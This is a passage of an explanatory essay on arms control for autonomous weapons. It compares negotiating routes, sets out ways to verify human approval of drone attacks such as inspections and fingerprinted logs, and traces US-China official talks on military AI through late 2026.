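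| A treaty among willing states | Fewer at first | Strongest | Binding on states that ratify |
| Non-binding declarations | From a few dozen states to about 60 | Good practice in testing, training and oversight | Political only |

#### Consensus in Geneva

The best precedent for the Geneva route is the 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people. States agreed to it before anyone had used such lasers widely, and few generals thought they were giving up anything important. Autonomous weapons are already more valuable than those lasers were. The parties agreed on another protocol in 2003, on clearing unexploded munitions after a war, but it doesn't ban any weapon.

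A consensus text would not bind Russia automatically. Each protocol to the convention applies only to states that separately consent to it, so Russia could spend two years weakening a text and then decline to join. The consensus rule gives the main powers a part in the drafting, which makes them more likely to join. If they show no sign of joining, the other states are accepting a weaker text without gaining those powers' participation.

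#### The General Assembly

States can get around a veto by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt it by vote. They did this with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and within a week the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Trump renounced the signature in 2019.

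In an August briefing, the coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the experts' text. By September there were 70, a majority of the 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. These states could ask the Assembly for a conference to negotiate from that text. The risk is that the result would resemble the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

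#### A treaty among willing states

Governments frustrated with the UN process on landmines left it. Canada invited them to negotiate a treaty in October 1996, and they signed the Ottawa Convention 14 months later. A similar group completed a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty can set stricter limits because it doesn't need the agreement of the most reluctant state. Human Rights Watch (2022) wanted a two-tier treaty whose bans would cover any autonomous weapon without meaningful human control.

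Fortune (2021) objects that this route may cost the host country millions of dollars and that the treaty would bind only the states that sign it. The second objection applies to every route. Supporters reply that a ban can change the behaviour of states outside it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stocks. In November 2024, however, it agreed to send such mines to Ukraine. Since then, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have moved to leave the treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The stigma of the ban seems to have worked best on states that did not expect to need the weapon.

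That is a bad sign for a ban on autonomous weapons, because states near Russia will want these weapons for the same reason. A treaty that only limited how states use them, such as by requiring a person to choose each human target, would restrict those states less than a ban and might last longer.

#### Declarations

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states undertake to review the legality of weapons, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train users, test systems throughout their lives and be able to deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. The first version also included a paragraph on human control over nuclear decisions, but the United States removed it before other states signed up.

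The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, aim for a broader membership. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

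Support fell as the texts became more specific, although the change of government in Washington must explain part of the last drop. Declarations are quick to agree and can cover decision-support software, which the Geneva talks on lethal weapons mostly leave out. However, a state can abandon one overnight. Declarations are most useful for spreading practices that governments have their own reasons to adopt, such as testing and legal review, but they offer almost no protection when the other side gains by cheating.

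### What an inspector could see

Suppose a treaty allows the howitzer drone only if a person approves each attack, and inspectors visit an air base to check.

Inspectors start by counting drones, launch vehicles, control stations and operators. American and Russian inspectors made similar counts under New START, the nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors can't learn who approves the attacks by counting drones, but the number of operators is a clue. If a unit plans to launch 500 drones in ten minutes and has ten operators, each operator has 12 seconds per attack. The state can reply that it has more operators in another city.

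Next they open a drone. If it has no radio receiver, it can't receive anyone's approval, so it breaks the rule. If it has one, it may still act without waiting for approval. A powerful processor isn't proof of a violation either, because drones also need one to navigate.

That leaves the software for inspectors to check. The part that recognises howitzers is a neural network, millions of numbers that no inspector can read like a set of instructions. Waiting for approval is probably handled by ordinary code, which is much easier to check, but the state has to agree to show it, and inspectors must then confirm that the same code is in the drone. They can do that by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short strings of characters computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file.

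A weapon's behavior can change after inspectors leave. For example, they might approve software that makes a drone return to base if it gets no answer. The next day, an engineer could send out an update that makes the drone attack if it gets no answer within ten seconds. The update would reach every drone within minutes, and another could reverse it before the next inspection. A missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build, and satellites can watch the work. Some weapons can be changed without an update. The crew of a Patriot battery can switch its mode from the console.

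#### Demonstrations

A state could show rivals that its drone can wait for human permission, but a demonstration would not prove that it always does. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they ran. Regulators tested the cars in laboratories for years without noticing. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent check for a weapon would be to observe how it operates in war.

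#### Preserved logs

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who work on arms control, proposed a way around this in 2013. After each attack, the state would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered, and send an international body only the record's digital fingerprint, which reveals nothing useful about the contents. If someone later alleged that a drone had attacked on its own, the state would open the record of that attack, and the body would check that it matched the fingerprint.

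Inspectors could also open records at random. If 5% of a state's attacks had no human approval and the records showed this accurately, a random sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). But a state that wanted to cheat would falsify those records or leave the attacks out. The fingerprint proves that nobody has changed a record since filing it, but inspectors cannot use it to detect a record that was false when filed or an attack that nobody logged. The method therefore works best when outsiders can count the attacks independently and compare their total with the records.

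#### Exchanging review practices

States can tell each other how they review weapons without revealing any results, as the eight countries that met in Australia in 2024 began to do. The A Coruña signatories encouraged each other to share information about national oversight where security allows. From this information, a rival learns whether a competent process exists, and may copy it, but can't learn whether anyone applied the process to a particular weapon.

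#### Rules about visible behaviour

States can avoid much of the verification problem by agreeing to limit behaviour that the other side can observe. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, such as not simulating attacks on each other, and their navies met every year to review incidents. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a version for autonomous systems in 2021. Two navies could, for example, agree to keep uncrewed boats at least a kilometre from crewed ships. Any ship with radar could check the distance, whatever software the boat runs. The rule wouldn't help them tell whether a person was in control, but it would prevent some of the accidents that raise that question.

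#### How much checking is enough

These measures would catch some violations and miss many. In the earlier table, a navy that secretly removes human approval gains 1 for a year. If the other side finds out and both abandon restraint for the next five years, the navy loses 1 in each of those years. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in five, so weak checks could be enough in peacetime. They are much less likely to deter a government that expects to fight next month, because it has little reason to care about the five years after that. An agreement on autonomy is therefore most likely to fail just before a war, so states should keep defences that don't depend on the other side's restraint.

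### The comparison with nuclear inspection

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI systems, and Guterres soon endorsed the idea. The comparison is partly apt, because inspectors could monitor AI chips much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium and plutonium. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which are housed in buildings that satellites can see. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that these chips regularly save a trace of the model in training, so that inspectors could later check what a data centre had been used for.

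This could work for agreements about the most advanced general-purpose models. It would help little with agreements about autonomous weapons, because software that recognises howitzers needs only a small model, which can be trained on a few ordinary processors and run on a cheap board inside the drone. Inspectors could not detect such software by accounting for a country's large data centres.

Critics also see a political problem with using nuclear inspections as a model for military AI. Nuclear inspectors mostly check states without nuclear weapons, while the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only where they choose. With military AI, the strongest states most need checking, so a treaty between rivals, such as New START, is a closer model. But New START depended on things inspectors could count.

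Nuclear verification has also worked less well than the comparison implies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons program partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Governments responded in 1997 with stronger inspection rules, which each state can choose whether to accept. This history suggests that a poor first version is not a good reason to reject AI verification. But the nuclear agency could improve its methods because enriching uranium leaves physical traces, while a reversed software update may leave none.

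The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a more discouraging precedent. It has no inspectors, and the equipment it would need to cover is also used to make vaccines. The Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons program in history. The ban still helped to make such weapons disreputable, but other states could not rely on it to know what the Soviet Union was doing.

### Contacts between the United States and China

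The United States and China, the two countries with the most to gain from a bilateral agreement, have been talking unofficially since 2019 through a dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The participants, who include former officials and retired officers, can't commit either government to anything, but they can discuss ideas that their governments aren't ready to endorse. They have spent part of the time compiling glossaries, which are useful because "control", for example, implies more in Chinese than in English.

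The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that the talks were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions, which the two presidents addressed in their statement that November.

Trump and Xi revived the official track in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump added that he was "not looking to open it up" because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch by 11 November, judging by a headline from the Russian state agency Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI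 Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026). The incident channel's details were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen that day. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

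These promises differ in scope. The first covers every military decision and would rule out a Patriot battery in automatic mode, unless switching it on counts as human involvement. The last covers only the decision to start a major operation, which no government has proposed leaving to software. Once a general had ordered the attack, thousands of drones could choose their own targets without breaking that promise.

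The Chinese account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent alongside Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports nearly the same words, and neither Chinese version mentions military decisions. Beijing may well agree with Bessent, since what he described is close to human primacy. But the two governments have not published a common statement that either could be accused of breaking.

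The circumstances were not encouraging. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Trump told the summit that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, then told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on joint guardrails. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

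The incident channel is the easiest of the proposed measures to make useful, because it needs no inspectors and neither side has to give up a weapon. If an uncrewed American boat rammed a Chinese patrol ship, the American officer on the line should be able to say within minutes whether anyone ordered it, whether other boats run the same software and whether the navy has recalled them. China could not immediately confirm whether anyone had ordered the ramming, but it could watch the other boats turn round. If the navy had also filed a digital fingerprint of the boat's log, China could later ask to see the log and check it against the fingerprint.

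A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China's defence ministry declined the call. The agreement should therefore name a duty office on each side, set a time limit for answering and require a weekly test call, so that each government finds out quickly if the other has stopped answering.
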